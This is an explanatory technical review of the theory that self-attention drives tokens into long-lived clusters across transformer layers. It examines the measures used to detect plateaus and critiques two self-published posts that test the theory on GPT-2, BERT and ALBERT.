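The clusters that form from a random start depend on β. At small β, all tokens merge. Above a threshold, one large cluster coexists with many tiny ones, and at still larger β only tiny clusters form. A fully merged cluster is stable against small disturbances but can break up under large ones. When a random disturbance of size ε scatters the tokens, their common direction adds equally to all scores and cancels from the attention weights, so only the scatter matters. If βε² is large enough, each token attends to its few nearest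 neighbors, and the cluster splits into many small ones.

### Attention that repels

If V is minus the identity, tokens still attend most to those they resemble, but move away from them. This may happen in trained models, since Karagodin and colleagues found attention heads in ALBERT with value matrices whose eigenvalues all have negative real parts.

Gao, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Nonequilibrium Phases of Repulsive Self-Attention*, study repulsive self-attention with layers that take a finite step. Each layer replaces a token's vector u with (1 − γ)u − γh, where h is the attention average, and rescales the result to the original length of u. On the circle, tokens that start almost evenly spaced stay that way when γ is small. When γ is larger, they may swing between two patterns or move chaotically.

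Repulsion can also hold clusters together. In a tight cluster, h is close to u, so the new vector is about (1 − 2γ)u. If γ is above 1/2, the cluster jumps to the opposite side at every layer. With many tokens and roughly even attention within the cluster, the step multiplies the length of the centre's vector by 2γ − 1 and a token's small deviation from it by 1 − γ. The cluster tightens if the second factor is smaller than the first, which happens when γ exceeds 2/3. Gao and colleagues find states with several such flipping clusters, whose centres drift and merge only after exponentially long times.

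This requires an attention output at least twice as long as the residual vector it is added to, which seems unlikely deep in a Pre-LN model, where the residual stream has grown long. If it did happen, every token would reverse direction from one layer to the next, but the similarities between tokens within each layer would stay constant.

### Skip connections and feed-forward blocks

Earlier, in 2021, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas studied what happens without the skip connection, which adds each block's output to the token's old vector. They found that pure attention "loses rank doubly exponentially with depth", so the tokens approach a single direction faster and faster.

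The identity-matrix case suggests why. Suppose the tokens lie within a small distance s of one another. Two tokens' scores then differ by about βs², ignoring a part common to all scores that cancels, so their attention weights differ by about the same fraction. The vectors they average differ by only s, so the averages differ by about βs³. With β = 1, a spread of 0.1 falls to about 0.001 after one layer and to about a billionth after two.

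With a skip connection, the old differences between vectors remain in the sum. If the old vector and the average both have length 1, the sum has length about 2, and rescaling it only halves the spread. The collapse is still exponential, but far slower than without the skip connection. Fedorov and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Noci and colleagues, who reduced the collapse by dividing the attention update by the square root of the number of layers, though some clustering remained.

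Feed-forward blocks are harder to assess. Fedorov and colleagues leave them out because they act on each token separately and so add no interaction between tokens. A feed-forward block gives identical tokens identical updates, so it can't split a perfectly tight cluster. But it can amplify small differences within a loose cluster, and it can move whole clusters towards or away from each other. If a feed-forward block turned a cluster by a hundredth of a radian at β = 20, the pull between two tokens at right angles would take about five million units of time to turn it that far. The exponential lifetime therefore doesn't automatically carry over, even if the grouping survives.

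Karagodin and colleagues call including feed-forward blocks an open challenge. They credit Cowsik and colleagues (2024) with accurately predicting the tokens' final arrangement in a model with these blocks, but that result relies on several approximations and doesn't cover how long the metastable clusters last.

The experimental evidence comes mainly from Pham, Nguyen The and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding*. Their theory has no normalisation, so tokens can shrink to zero or grow without limit, depending on the attention matrices. Growing tokens can move apart and still come to point in the same direction. They tested the theory on a 24-layer transformer trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, constraining its attention matrices to satisfy the conditions for either shrinkage or growth.

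Without layer normalisation and feed-forward blocks, the tokens shrank or grew as predicted. When they grew, two-dimensional projections showed groups of tokens moving in similar directions. The groups also appeared in the deeper layers of two other versions, one with layer normalisation and one with both components. Pham and colleagues report similar groups in GPT-2 without any constraints.

Feed-forward blocks do not seem to prevent clustering by direction. The evidence for persistence is weaker, because a projection onto two dimensions can make separate groups overlap or distinct directions look alike. The projection also doesn't show whether the groups would re-form after a disturbance or how long they would last with more layers.

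Pham and colleagues also measured perplexity on the WikiText-103 test set, where lower is better. Models scored 32.07 under the growth constraint, 33.05 under the shrinking constraint and 32.37 with no constraint. This suggests that shrinkage towards zero does some harm, but it isn't evidence about directional collapse, because tokens can shrink without merging into one direction.

| Assumption dropped | Predicted end state | Do long-lived intermediate clusters remain? |
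| --- | --- | --- |
| Every token attends to every other (causal mask instead) | One cluster, at the first token's starting direction | Yes in simulation, but unproven |
| V is the identity (distinct positive eigenvalues instead, with causal mask) | Two opposite clusters, partly proven | Unknown |
| All layers share the same V (random V instead) | Merged or opposite, proven for two tokens | None seen in simulation |
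| N and d are finite (both infinite instead) | Permanent clusters are possible | No, because the clusters never merge |
| Attention attracts (V = minus the identity instead) | Even spacing, oscillation, chaos or flipping clusters | Yes, for some large steps |
| No feed-forward blocks | No general prediction | Groups appear in deeper layers, but their lifetime is unknown |

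## How are plateaus across layers measured?

To find a plateau, researchers reduce each layer's token cloud to a number, or compare each layer with the one before it, and then apply a rule for when the resulting series counts as flat. The usual measures respond to very different changes in the cloud, so what a flat series means depends on the measure.

All of these measures can be applied to one example, a prompt whose 100 tokens form two clusters of 50 with centres at right angles. Within each cluster, the vectors point in almost exactly the same direction, with just enough scatter for every token to have a single nearest neighbour.

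### Mass near 1

*Part 1* uses the share of token pairs whose cosine similarity exceeds 0.9:

M = (number of pairs with sᵢⱼ > 0.9) / (n(n − 1)/2).

The example has 4,950 pairs. Each cluster contains 50 × 49/2 = 1,225 of them, so M is 2,450/4,950, or about 0.49. *Part 1* mistakenly gives M as 0 for two perfectly separated, equal clusters, because no pair that spans the two clusters is near 1. The definition and the post's own code also count the pairs inside each cluster. For k tight clusters of equal size, M is roughly 1/k.

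A flat run of M means the number of very similar pairs stays about the same. M doesn't determine the number of clusters, since one cluster of 70 tokens plus 30 scattered ones also gives 0.49. M also depends on a sharp cut-off. If the similarity within both clusters fell from 0.91 to 0.89, a change of about two and a half degrees, M would drop from 0.49 to 0. A sudden jump in M is therefore weak evidence that clusters have merged.

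### Effective rank

Effective rank describes the whole cloud. Write the tokens' vectors as the rows of a matrix. Its singular values σ₁, σ₂, … measure how strongly the cloud extends along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, turn them into shares pₖ = σₖ/(σ₁ + σ₂ + …) and define

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ).

A cloud that extends equally along r directions has effective rank r. The two-cluster example has two singular values of about √50 each, so its effective rank is about 2.

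*The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) notes that one could also compute the shares from the squared singular values. Squaring makes no difference for two perfectly tight clusters, but it matters a lot once they have some width. Suppose the vectors have 768 dimensions and each token lies about 6 degrees from its cluster's centre, in a random direction. Tokens in the same cluster still have a similarity of 0.99, and M is still 0.49. But the scatter adds 98 small singular values of about 0.1 each to the two large ones of about 7.1. The small values make up 40% of the total without squaring, which raises the effective rank to about 19, but only 1% with squaring, which gives an effective rank of about 2.2.

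*Part 1* describes the squared version of effective rank, but its code uses the unsquared one, as Roy and Vetterli did. A high effective rank in its results therefore doesn't rule out a small number of fairly tight clusters.

Another common measure, the participation ratio, is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows that it never exceeds the entropy-based measure for the same shares, and that the two match when all non-zero shares are equal.

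Roy and Vetterli prove that effective rank doesn't change when you rotate the cloud, rescale it or swap rows of the matrix, which makes tokens trade places. A flat run therefore shows only that the cloud keeps using about the same number of directions, and both the directions and the tokens that lie along them may change.

### HDBSCAN and its noise label

Neither number identifies the groups, so *Part 1* finds them with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that doesn't require the number of clusters in advance. It starts from the distance d(a, b) = 1 − (cosine similarity of a and b) and computes each token's core distance, the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. It then replaces d(a, b) with the largest of d(a, b) and the two tokens' core distances, which pushes tokens in sparse regions further from all other tokens.

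Next, the algorithm connects all tokens in a tree with the smallest possible total length and removes the links from longest to shortest. This splits the tokens into smaller and smaller groups, and the algorithm keeps the groups that persist over the widest range of cut-off lengths. It labels tokens outside these groups −1, for noise.

A noise token is one without a cluster. *Part 1* suggests that a layer with 30% noise may be in the middle of a transition. But the share of noise tokens also depends on the min_samples setting, and hdbscan's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that lower values produce less noise. The share can be compared between layers if the settings stay fixed, but it isn't a direct count of tokens moving between clusters.

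The count also depends on the minimum cluster size. *Part 1* sets it to 2, so that a single pair of tokens can be a cluster, whereas the default in hdbscan's *API Reference* is 5. By default, the software also never returns just one cluster. If the example's two clusters merged, the algorithm would have to divide the merged cloud into smaller groups or label its tokens as noise, so the count would not go from 2 to 1.

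HDBSCAN finds two clusters in the example, and would still find two if they moved much closer together, because by default it chooses clusters using only relative distances. A constant count therefore doesn't show that the clusters stay the same distance apart, nor does it show that they have the same members.

### Linear CKA

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two layers directly. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced it as a way to compare what different neural networks compute from the same inputs. At each layer, one subtracts the average vector from every token and then takes the inner product of every pair of tokens. This gives one table of numbers per layer, K and L, and

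CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where the sums run over all i and j. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes this as the cosine of the angle between the two tables. It runs from 0 to 1.

Rotating the whole cloud or rescaling it evenly leaves CKA at 1, but stretching it more along some directions than others generally lowers it. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) notes that CKA is not invariant to every invertible linear map.

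In the two-cluster example, K has entries of about ½ for tokens in the same cluster and −½ for tokens in different ones. If m tokens from each cluster trade places before the next layer, then

CKA = (1 − m/25)².

Swapping one token from each cluster lowers CKA to 0.92, and swapping 25 from each lowers it to 0. Swapping all 50 returns it to 1, which is correct because the same tokens are still grouped together.

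CKA is exactly 0 when four tokens in two tight pairs at right angles, A with B and C with D, regroup as A with C and B with D. The post *Part 1* wrongly says that CKA barely changes in this case. Its claim does hold when tokens rearrange inside a cluster. Every token can then get a new nearest neighbour while CKA stays above 0.999, because differences within the clusters are tiny compared with the gap between them. *RL's Razor* (2025) describes a variant, CKNNA, which compares only pairs that are among each other's nearest neighbours in both layers.

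CKA also doesn't detect two clusters slowly moving closer together. This movement shrinks every entry of K by the same factor, which the formula divides out, so CKA would stay at 1 until the clusters merge. With three or more clusters, CKA does change if some gaps shrink faster than others.

Clusters can change steadily during a flat run of CKA because *Part 1* compares each layer only with the previous one. If one new token from each cluster crossed over at every layer, CKA between adjacent layers would stay at 0.92. But after 25 layers the clusters would be thoroughly mixed, and CKA between the first layer and the last would be 0. Comparing every layer with the first layer of the run would reveal this change.

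The standard formula for CKA is also biased, partly because its sum includes each item's product with itself, as Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) show in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*. Those terms matter less as the number of items grows, so the bias they cause is largest for short prompts.

*Part 1* leaves out CKA and nearest-neighbour stability at layers with an effective rank below 2, on the grounds that the cloud is too close to a single point. This threshold can also exclude layers with two distinct clusters. Two perfectly tight clusters have an ordinary rank of 2, and Roy and Vetterli prove that effective rank never exceeds ordinary rank. The effective rank equals 2 here only if the two singular values are equal, which for vectors of equal length means clusters of the same size at right angles. Orthogonal clusters of 80 and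 20 tokens have an effective rank of 1.9, so the rule would exclude them. Some scatter within the clusters would raise the effective rank above the threshold.

### Nearest-neighbour stability

Nearest-neighbour stability is the share of tokens whose nearest neighbour is the same as at the previous layer:

S = (number of tokens i with the same nearest neighbour at layers l and l + 1) / n.

Suppose 25 randomly chosen tokens from each cluster trade places, and each token keeps its small deviation from the centre. Each token then has only 24 of its 49 original companions, and any of the 25 newcomers may be its nearest neighbour, so S should be about 24/74, or 0.32.

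S responds strongly to reshuffling inside a cluster, even though this leaves the cluster intact, and it can miss changes in cluster membership. For example, if each cluster consists of 25 very tight pairs and a dozen whole pairs move to the other cluster, every token keeps its nearest neighbour and S stays at 1. CKA would fall sharply in this case, so high values of S and CKA together are more convincing than a high value of either alone.

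*Part 1* also follows each token to its nearest neighbour, then to that token's nearest neighbour, and so on, and treats the closed loops as stable groups. Each step is no longer than the one before, so a loop of more than two tokens can only close if all its steps are the same length. Unless there are exact ties, the method therefore finds only pairs of mutual nearest neighbours, which may be only a small part of a cluster.

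### Following clusters by their members

The most direct way to check persistence is to compare membership lists. *Part 1* takes each HDBSCAN cluster A at one layer and each cluster B at the next and computes their Jaccard overlap,

J = (tokens in both A and B) / (tokens in A or B or both),

ignoring noise tokens. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one matching with the largest total overlap. A matched cluster continues, provided that J is at least 0.1. A new cluster without a match is a birth, and an old one without a match is a death. If an unmatched old cluster overlaps by at least 0.1 with a new cluster that already has a match, the post records a merger.

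When 25 tokens from each cluster trade places, each new cluster shares 25 tokens with each old one, so every overlap J is 25/75, or 0.33. This is down from 1 but still above 0.1, so the tracker reports that both clusters continue. No trade of any size could break the tracks in this example, because at least half of each new cluster's tokens always come from one of the old clusters.

In a prompt with many clusters, a cluster of 50 tokens could continue as another cluster of 50 with only 10 in common. For clusters of equal size, the cut-off would have to be above 1/3 to guarantee that most tokens stay. Even then, the tokens in a long track could change gradually until none of the original ones remained.

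The cut-off also excludes mergers of small clusters into much larger ones from the count. If a cluster of 5 joins one of 55, its overlap with the result is 5/60, or 0.08, so the tracker records a death. It records a split as one cluster that continues and another that is born.

The table shows how three changes to the example affect each measure. The last change reduces the angle between the clusters from 90 degrees to 30 and leaves them otherwise unchanged.

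| Measure | No change | 25 tokens from each cluster trade places | Tokens reshuffle inside their clusters | Clusters approach to 30 degrees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mass near 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Effective rank (unsquared) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.7 |
| HDBSCAN cluster count | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| CKA with the previous layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Nearest-neighbour stability | 1 | 0.32 | about 0.02 | 1 |
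| Jaccard overlap of matched clusters | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

Only effective rank detects the clusters approaching each other, and only the three comparisons between layers detect the trade. Mass near 1 would stay at 0.49 until the clusters came within 26 degrees of each other, then jump to 1.

### When does a series count as flat?

*Part 1* calls a run of layers a plateau if

(largest value − smallest value) / |mean value|

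stays below a tolerance. The tolerance is 0.10 for mass near 1, 0.05 for effective rank, 0.02 for CKA and nearest-neighbour stability, and 0.5 for cluster counts. The program looks for three consecutive layers that satisfy the rule and then extends the run one layer at a time until the rule fails.

Take an invented series for mass near 1 over ten layers:

0.10, 0.30, 0.46, 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.53, 0.55, 0.70, 0.95.

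Layers 3 to 5 have a range of 0.03 and a mean of 0.477, which gives a ratio of 0.06, so a plateau begins at layer 3. Adding layer 6 raises the ratio to 0.08, and adding layer 7 raises it to 0.14, so the plateau ends at layer 6. Other settings give different results for the same series.

| Tolerance | Minimum run | Plateaus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 3 layers | none |
| 0.05 | 3 layers | layers 4–6 |
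| 0.10 | 3 layers | layers 3–6 |
| 0.20 | 3 layers | layers 3–8 |
| 0.10 | 2 layers | layers 3–6 and 7–8 |
| 0.10 | 5 layers | none |

The series provides no basis for choosing one of these rows over the others, so a study that reports plateaus should show that they remain under reasonable changes to both settings.

The rule works badly near zero because it divides by the mean. In a prompt of 100 tokens, which has 4,950 pairs, the values 0.010, 0.012 and 0.011 differ by only about 10 pairs but fail, with a ratio of 0.18. The values 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98 differ by about 400 pairs but pass, with a ratio of 0.085. A run of exact zeros also passes, so layers where no two tokens are similar can count as a plateau.

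*Part 1* acknowledges the problem for one of its other measures, the Fiedler value, which is close to 0 when attention divides the tokens into groups that hardly attend to each other. The rule may miss a plateau there, just where one would hope to find it. For quantities that run from 0 to 1, a limit on the range itself would avoid the problem.

Cluster counts have the opposite problem. Because the rule divides by the mean, a tolerance of 0.5 allows real changes in a count. The post says it allows none, which would be true without the division. The counts 2, 3, 3 pass with a ratio of 0.375, and a count that varies between 40 and 60 around a mean of 50 also passes.

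The rule also sets no minimum CKA, so a series that stays at 0.6 still qualifies as a plateau, even though that value means substantial change at every layer.

*Part 1* identifies plateaus for its later analyses using only mass near 1. It also runs a stricter check, which requires at least two of six measures to have a plateau at the same layer. But three of the six, mass near 1, effective rank and the HDBSCAN count, don't change when tokens swap clusters in the example. Two of them can therefore have a plateau at the same layer even if the clusters' members change. A better check would require at least one measure that compares the tokens themselves, such as Jaccard overlap with the first layer of the run.

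### Topological features that persist

Topological data analysis describes the shape of a point cloud by its connected pieces, loops and cavities. *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models* (Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) uses a version called zigzag persistence, which records the layer where each of these features appears and the layer where it disappears.

At each layer, the method links every point to its k nearest neighbours. It fills in a triangle when all three sides are present, and does the same for tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional counterparts. Four points linked in a ring, with no link across it, leave a hole. Between each pair of adjacent layers, the method inserts their intersection, which contains only the links and filled shapes that exist in both. A hole persists if the method can trace it from one layer through the intersection to the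 next.

A connected piece is the feature closest to a cluster, but tracking connected pieces would be far stricter than matching clusters by Jaccard overlap. A single token that was in one cluster before a step and in another after it would link the two pieces, and the method would no longer count them as separate features that persist.

Gardinazzi and colleagues mostly report loops instead, because these are by far the most numerous. They choose k = 4, which gives the largest total number of holes. Their main measure is

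Z(l₁, l₂) = (holes present at every layer from l₁ to l₂) / (holes present at l₁).

For each layer, they average Z over all other layers, weighting each by its distance raised to a power α. A positive α emphasises long-lived holes, and a negative α emphasises short-lived ones. In four models with 32 layers each (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Pythia), the average for α = 2 peaks in the middle layers. They conclude that the points rearrange rapidly at the start, keep fairly stable relative positions through the middle layers, and rearrange rapidly again in the last two or three layers.

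Part of that peak comes from the averaging. Suppose the number of holes is constant and a fifth of them are replaced at every layer, so that holes are equally durable at all depths. With α = 2, the average would still be about five times as high at layer 16 as at layer 1. This is because layer 16 is at most 16 layers from any other, while layer 1 is up to 31 layers away, and few holes survive that long. The averaging can't explain the whole peak, since holes born in the second half of Llama 3 also tend to live longer in the unweighted counts.

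However, persistent loops don't show that clusters persist. A ring of points can keep its links without being denser than its surroundings, and a tight cluster may contain no lasting loop. Each set of points also comes from the last tokens of 500 separate prompts, so the stability concerns how prompts are positioned relative to one another. Testing the clustering theory this way would require building the same complexes from the tokens of a single prompt and tracking their connected components.

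## What have tests on GPT-2, BERT and ALBERT found?

Tokens align in most of the trained models that researchers have tested, but to very different degrees. The evidence that tokens form several clusters and stay in them is much weaker. Nearly all of it comes from two self-published posts, which contradict each other on several points.

### The ALBERT histograms

The first evidence from a trained model came from Geshkovski and colleagues' histograms for ALBERT-xlarge, which show more and more token pairs aligning in deeper layers.

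*Part 1* later measured this for the same model. Mass near 1 stays below about 0.30 even after 48 passes through the model's layer, twice its trained depth. Three tight clusters of roughly equal size would give about that value, but so would one cluster with 55% of the tokens and the rest scattered. The effective rank stays above about 55. So the histograms show tokens that have begun to align but are still far from collapse, even after 48 passes.

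### Two posts and eight models

*Part 1* and its companion post appeared in July 2026 on LessWrong, a forum without peer review. The companion post labels its description of the set-up and its explanations of the measures as machine-generated. *Part 1* includes mostly the same passages without the label.

Both posts use the same eight trained models: four sizes of GPT-2 (12 to 48 layers), BERT-base (12 layers), BERT-large (24 layers), ALBERT-base and ALBERT-xlarge. The designs date from 2018 and 2019, and the largest model, GPT-2 XL, has only 1.5 billion parameters. ALBERT repeats a single layer, 12 times in ALBERT-base and 24 times in ALBERT-xlarge as trained, so the experiments can also run both for up to 48 iterations. As controls, the posts use GPT-2 large and ALBERT-base with random weights.

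Seven of the nine prompts are between about 300 and 512 tokens long: a Wikipedia article on Charlotte Brontë, a letter from 1861, an academic text on transformers, a passage from the *Iliad*, some Python code, a page of Camus in French and some LaTeX mathematics. The eighth is two unrelated sentences, about 23 tokens in total, and the ninth repeats a full stop many times as a control. The prompts are reasonably varied, but most kinds of text appear only once. *Part 1* claims that its results hold for Greek, although it lists the *Iliad* passage as English.

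### How closely the tokens align

According to *Part 1*, clustering is universal. Its own figures vary a lot from model to model.

| Model | Mass near 1 | Effective rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | reaches 0.87–0.97 | falls to about 1.6 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.01–0.16 | about 5–55 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.01–0.16 | no figure |
| ALBERT-base, 12 iterations | about 0 | no figure |
| ALBERT-base, run much longer | about 1 | about 1.4 |
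| ALBERT-xlarge, up to 48 iterations | below 0.30 | above 55 |
| Untrained GPT-2 large | about 0.75 | no figure |
| Untrained ALBERT-base | 1.0 by about layer 3 | 1.1–1.6 |

The highest values don't fit a state with several clusters. If the aligned tokens of GPT-2 small form tight clusters, a mass of 0.87 near 1 means that a single cluster contains at least 87% of the tokens, which is closer to collapse.

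The lowest values are hard to interpret. In a 450-token prompt, a value of 0.01 corresponds to about 1,000 of the 101,025 pairs. One group of 45 tokens could produce that many, and some of the pairs may be repetitions of a common word.

ALBERT-base has hardly any highly similar token pairs at its trained depth of 12 layers. It collapses only when it runs for longer, by about iteration 24. The companion post puts the collapse at around layer 20 and reports that the effective rank stays high through the 12 trained layers and begins to fall just afterwards. It also notes that a collapsed model can only repeat the same token or two. ALBERT-base was never trained to run past 12 layers, so its collapse there is weak evidence about what it does in normal use.

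### An effective rank of 1.6 or 250?

The companion post reports that trained models use about 250 dimensions, measured by effective rank, whatever their width. But *Part 1* reports about 1.6 for GPT-2 small, which suggests almost a single point rather than a cloud spread across many dimensions.

Some of this conflict may come from the measure. If 450 vectors of length 1 all have a pairwise similarity of 0.95, the largest singular value is about 20.7 and the other 449 are about 0.22 each. Those small values add up to about 100, so the unsquared effective rank is about 250, even though mass near 1 is 1. A rank of 250 is therefore compatible with nearly all of GPT-2 small's tokens pointing the same way.

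The low figure may come from differences in vector length. *Part 1* computes its main effective rank on the raw vectors and a second version, for reporting, on vectors of equal length. If we add to the example a token whose vector is 1,000 times as long as the others and at right angles to them, the raw rank drops from about 250 to about 2.6, while the equal-length rank hardly changes. Both figures could be correct if the companion post plots the equal-length version.

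The posts also used different cutoffs for effective rank. The companion post stops plotting CKA for ALBERT-base below 3, whereas *Part 1* uses 2 and mentions that the cutoff was previously 3.

*Part 1* and the companion post also differ on the trend. *Part 1* describes every model's cloud as collapsing onto fewer and fewer dimensions. In the companion post, the rank of the GPT-2 models drops at the start, recovers a little, dips again about a third of the way through, then climbs slowly until it falls at the very end. By that account, the trained GPT-2 models spread their tokens out through most of their depth.

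### Any close pair can be a cluster

Both posts use HDBSCAN to find clusters, with a minimum cluster size of 2. In the companion post, about half of the tokens belong to clusters, and all the trained models have about 50 clusters. For a 450-token prompt, that would be an average of four or five tokens per cluster.

Groups this small can arise without any clustering force. If 450 vectors point in random directions in 768 dimensions, their similarities are almost independent. Two tokens are mutual nearest neighbours when their similarity is the largest of the 897 that involve either token, which has a probability of about 1/897. With 101,025 pairs of tokens, we should expect about 113 such pairs, containing about half of the tokens.

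HDBSCAN might not keep all of these pairs, because its output also depends on other settings, but a minimum cluster size of 2 doesn't exclude any of them. Without the result for scattered vectors, we can't tell how many of the 50 clusters reflect more than chance.

Most of the prompts have similar lengths, which may explain why the counts are similar in all the models. If the algorithm mostly finds small local groups, the count should depend mainly on the number of tokens. This explanation is simpler than the possibility raised in the companion post, that the similar counts point to something universal.

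Some evidence suggests that the groups are real. In trained GPT-2 large, two tokens with a similarity above 0.9 are almost always in the same HDBSCAN cluster. *Part 1* also describes the groups at its plateau layers as semantically coherent, and distinguishes groups of different words from repetitions of one word. But the theory requires groups that form as the tokens move, and related words can be close from the start because the model's initial vectors already encode some of their meaning.

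### How long the clusters last

*Part 1* reports cluster lifespans for one run, ALBERT-base on the Wikipedia prompt at 48 iterations. Its tracker detects about 287 clusters, which last about 5 layers on average and about 27 at most. It also detects roughly 57 mergers, most of them early.

A mean lifespan of 5 layers isn't long by the theory's standards, because it is about as long as the formation phase. *Part 1* describes the clusters as forming within the first several layers. The average may combine some large, durable clusters with many short-lived pairs, but the reported figures don't separate the two.

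Even the longest lifespan is doubtful. ALBERT-base collapses by about iteration 24, so a cluster that lasts 27 layers almost certainly extends into the collapsed part of the run, where HDBSCAN can still divide the points into groups. The trained model also has only 12 layers, less than half the cluster's lifespan.

Most of the clusters also seem to end without merging. The 287 tracks have a mean length of 5 layers, which implies about 30 clusters at a typical layer. If about 30 survive to the end and 57 merge, some 200 disappear from the record. In the self-attention model, clusters disappear only by merging. The tracker records some mergers as deaths, so these disappearances don't show that clusters dissolve, but they give little support to the prediction that clusters merge one after another.

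For the other models, the evidence is less specific. *Part 1* finds that on real prompts, CKA and nearest-neighbour stability stay flat over the same runs of layers. This is the best sign of persistence in either post, because CKA measures the overall arrangement of tokens and nearest-neighbour stability tracks individual tokens. The companion post finds CKA close to 1 in all the models it plots, apart from a large drop in ALBERT around the end of its trained depth. Because CKA is close to 1 almost everywhere, it can't identify which layers form a special state.

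Running a model again on the same prompt gives the same plateaus, which *Part 1* also treats as evidence that they are reproducible. Almost any measurement would repeat in this way, because a model with fixed weights does the same calculation each time. Comparing different prompts is a better test. In ALBERT the plateaus begin at about the same layer for all prompts, but in the larger GPT-2 models the starting layer depends on the prompt. This contradicts the summary of *Part 1*, which attributes the timing to the weights and not to the prompt.

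### When a collapsed model counts as metastable

*Part 1* confirms metastability only if clusters last at least three times as long as they took to form. The test originally identified plateaus from the mass near 1, which also stays flat once all tokens have merged.

Untrained ALBERT passed this test because it had collapsed. If it collapses at layer 3 and stays collapsed, the ratio is 9/3 = 3 at 12 iterations and 45/3 = 15 at 48. Running the collapsed model for longer would therefore seem to strengthen the evidence for metastability. *Part 1* acknowledges this problem and does not report its ratios.

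A revised version starts timing at the first plateau with an average of at least 1.5 clusters and stops when the cluster count falls to 1 or the structure decays. The count comes from HDBSCAN, which by default never returns a single cluster, so the revised version could miss a collapse too, unless the decay rule detects it.

The remaining evidence is a qualitative observation that tokens change quickly in the first layers and slowly afterwards. This doesn't show that anything holds the clusters together.

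### The causal mask and the attention graph

If clusters hold together because their tokens attend to one another, tokens should attend mostly within their own cluster. *Part 1* tests this with the Fiedler value, which is near 0 when tokens split into groups that attend little to each other. It first applies Sinkhorn normalisation to each attention matrix, alternately rescaling the rows and columns until every row and column sums to 1.

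In GPT-2, every attention head appeared to divide the tokens into clusters on every prompt. GPT-2 with random weights gave the same result, with a Fiedler value of about 0.000. *Part 1* therefore attributes the apparent clustering to the causal mask and suspends its claim about GPT-2.

Under a causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so the first row of the attention matrix has a single entry, which must be 1. The first column must also sum to 1, so its other entries must be 0. The second token can then attend only to itself, and the same reasoning applies to each later token. The only causal matrix whose rows and columns all sum to 1 is therefore the identity, where no token attends to any other. Sinkhorn normalisation pushes every causal attention matrix towards the identity, whatever the model has learned.

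*Part 1* tries to correct for the mask by subtracting the Fiedler value of uniform causal attention. But its code then labels any head with a value below 0.3 as a cluster head. A head with uniform causal attention gets 0 after the subtraction, so the code still labels it a cluster head.

The companion post reports the opposite result for the control. In its plots, GPT-2 with random weights has a relatively high and steady Fiedler value, higher than the trained model's. The post concludes from this that training cuts connections between tokens. If the random model's value is really about 0.000, as *Part 1* reports, training would have no connections to cut, at least by this measure.

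ALBERT has no causal mask, so the test is more informative there. Some heads in trained ALBERT have low Fiedler values, whereas all heads in the untrained version have values of about 0.97. This suggests that training creates separate attention groups. However, *Part 1* classifies heads only at layers with an effective rank of at least 10, and the effective rank in untrained ALBERT falls to between 1.1 and 1.6 almost immediately, so the untrained values must come from very few layers.

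For ALBERT and BERT, *Part 1* also reports that layers with low Fiedler values tend to have more HDBSCAN clusters. This agrees with the theory, but two quantities that both rise or fall with depth will be correlated even if neither affects the other.

The companion post finds that in GPT-2 large, from about layer 7 onwards, tokens outside any cluster receive almost 90% of the attention, although they make up about half of the tokens. It suggests that one token at a fixed position may receive most of this attention. A heavily attended token may still have little effect on the others, because the vector it contributes may be short. But if clustered tokens receive little more than a tenth of the attention, it is hard to argue that they stay clustered by attending to one another.

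*Part 1* also finds that attention becomes more concentrated with depth, and takes this as a sign of high β, where the theory predicts metastability. In the theory, a high β concentrates attention on similar tokens. Attention concentrated on one fixed token looks just as sharp but doesn't have the same effect, so the sharper attention is weaker evidence for metastability than it seems.

### Where the interaction energy falls

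In the self-attention model, the interaction energy never falls. *Part 1* measures this energy in trained models at several values of β, counting any drop of more than 0.1% from one layer to the next as a fall. In every trained model, the energy falls at least once for every prompt and every β, though it still ends higher than it began.

The companion post shows that in GPT-2 large at β = 1, tokens outside the clusters and tokens in different clusters move apart, and even tokens in the same cluster drift apart slightly. The energy doesn't recover until the end of the model. In ALBERT, the energy has a low point around the trained depth, where the model would normally produce its output, so the tokens are relatively spread out there.

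*Part 1* treats the energy prediction as falsified for trained models, but the falls in energy only show that these models don't meet the theorem's assumptions. *Yet Another Training Metric 1*, a June 2025 blog post, had already criticised the theory for "questionably strong assumptions", such as constant weights and an identity value matrix. It points out that attention heads in different layers can build on one another in a non-trivial way only if the weights change with depth.

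The rule for counting falls is also more sensitive at higher β, although *Part 1* argues that a relative threshold gives a fall the same meaning at every β. If all similarities drop by a small amount δ, the energy drops by a fraction of about βδ. A fall of 0.1% therefore requires a drop in similarity of 0.01 at β = 0.1, but only 0.001 at β = 1 and 0.0001 at β = 10. Untrained ALBERT shows falls only at high β and after many iterations, long after it has collapsed. These falls may just be tiny fluctuations that the rule counts because β is high.

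*Part 1* makes the larger claim that the value matrix repels tokens and that in trained ALBERT this repulsion keeps the clusters apart. A fall in energy implies that some tokens moved apart, but not that the value matrix moved them. The feed-forward block could have done so just as well. To show that repulsion keeps the clusters apart, an experiment would have to remove it and find that they merge.

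The posts disagree about untrained GPT-2 here too. The companion post says that the model's energy rises steadily. *Part 1* finds falls on most prompts, although its summary says that random models generally show a steady rise. A drop of 0.2% would count as a fall in the numerical test but would be invisible on most plots, which may fully explain the disagreement. The random weights may also differ, since the companion post matches their norms to those of the trained weights, while *Part 1* describes the value maps as orthogonal.

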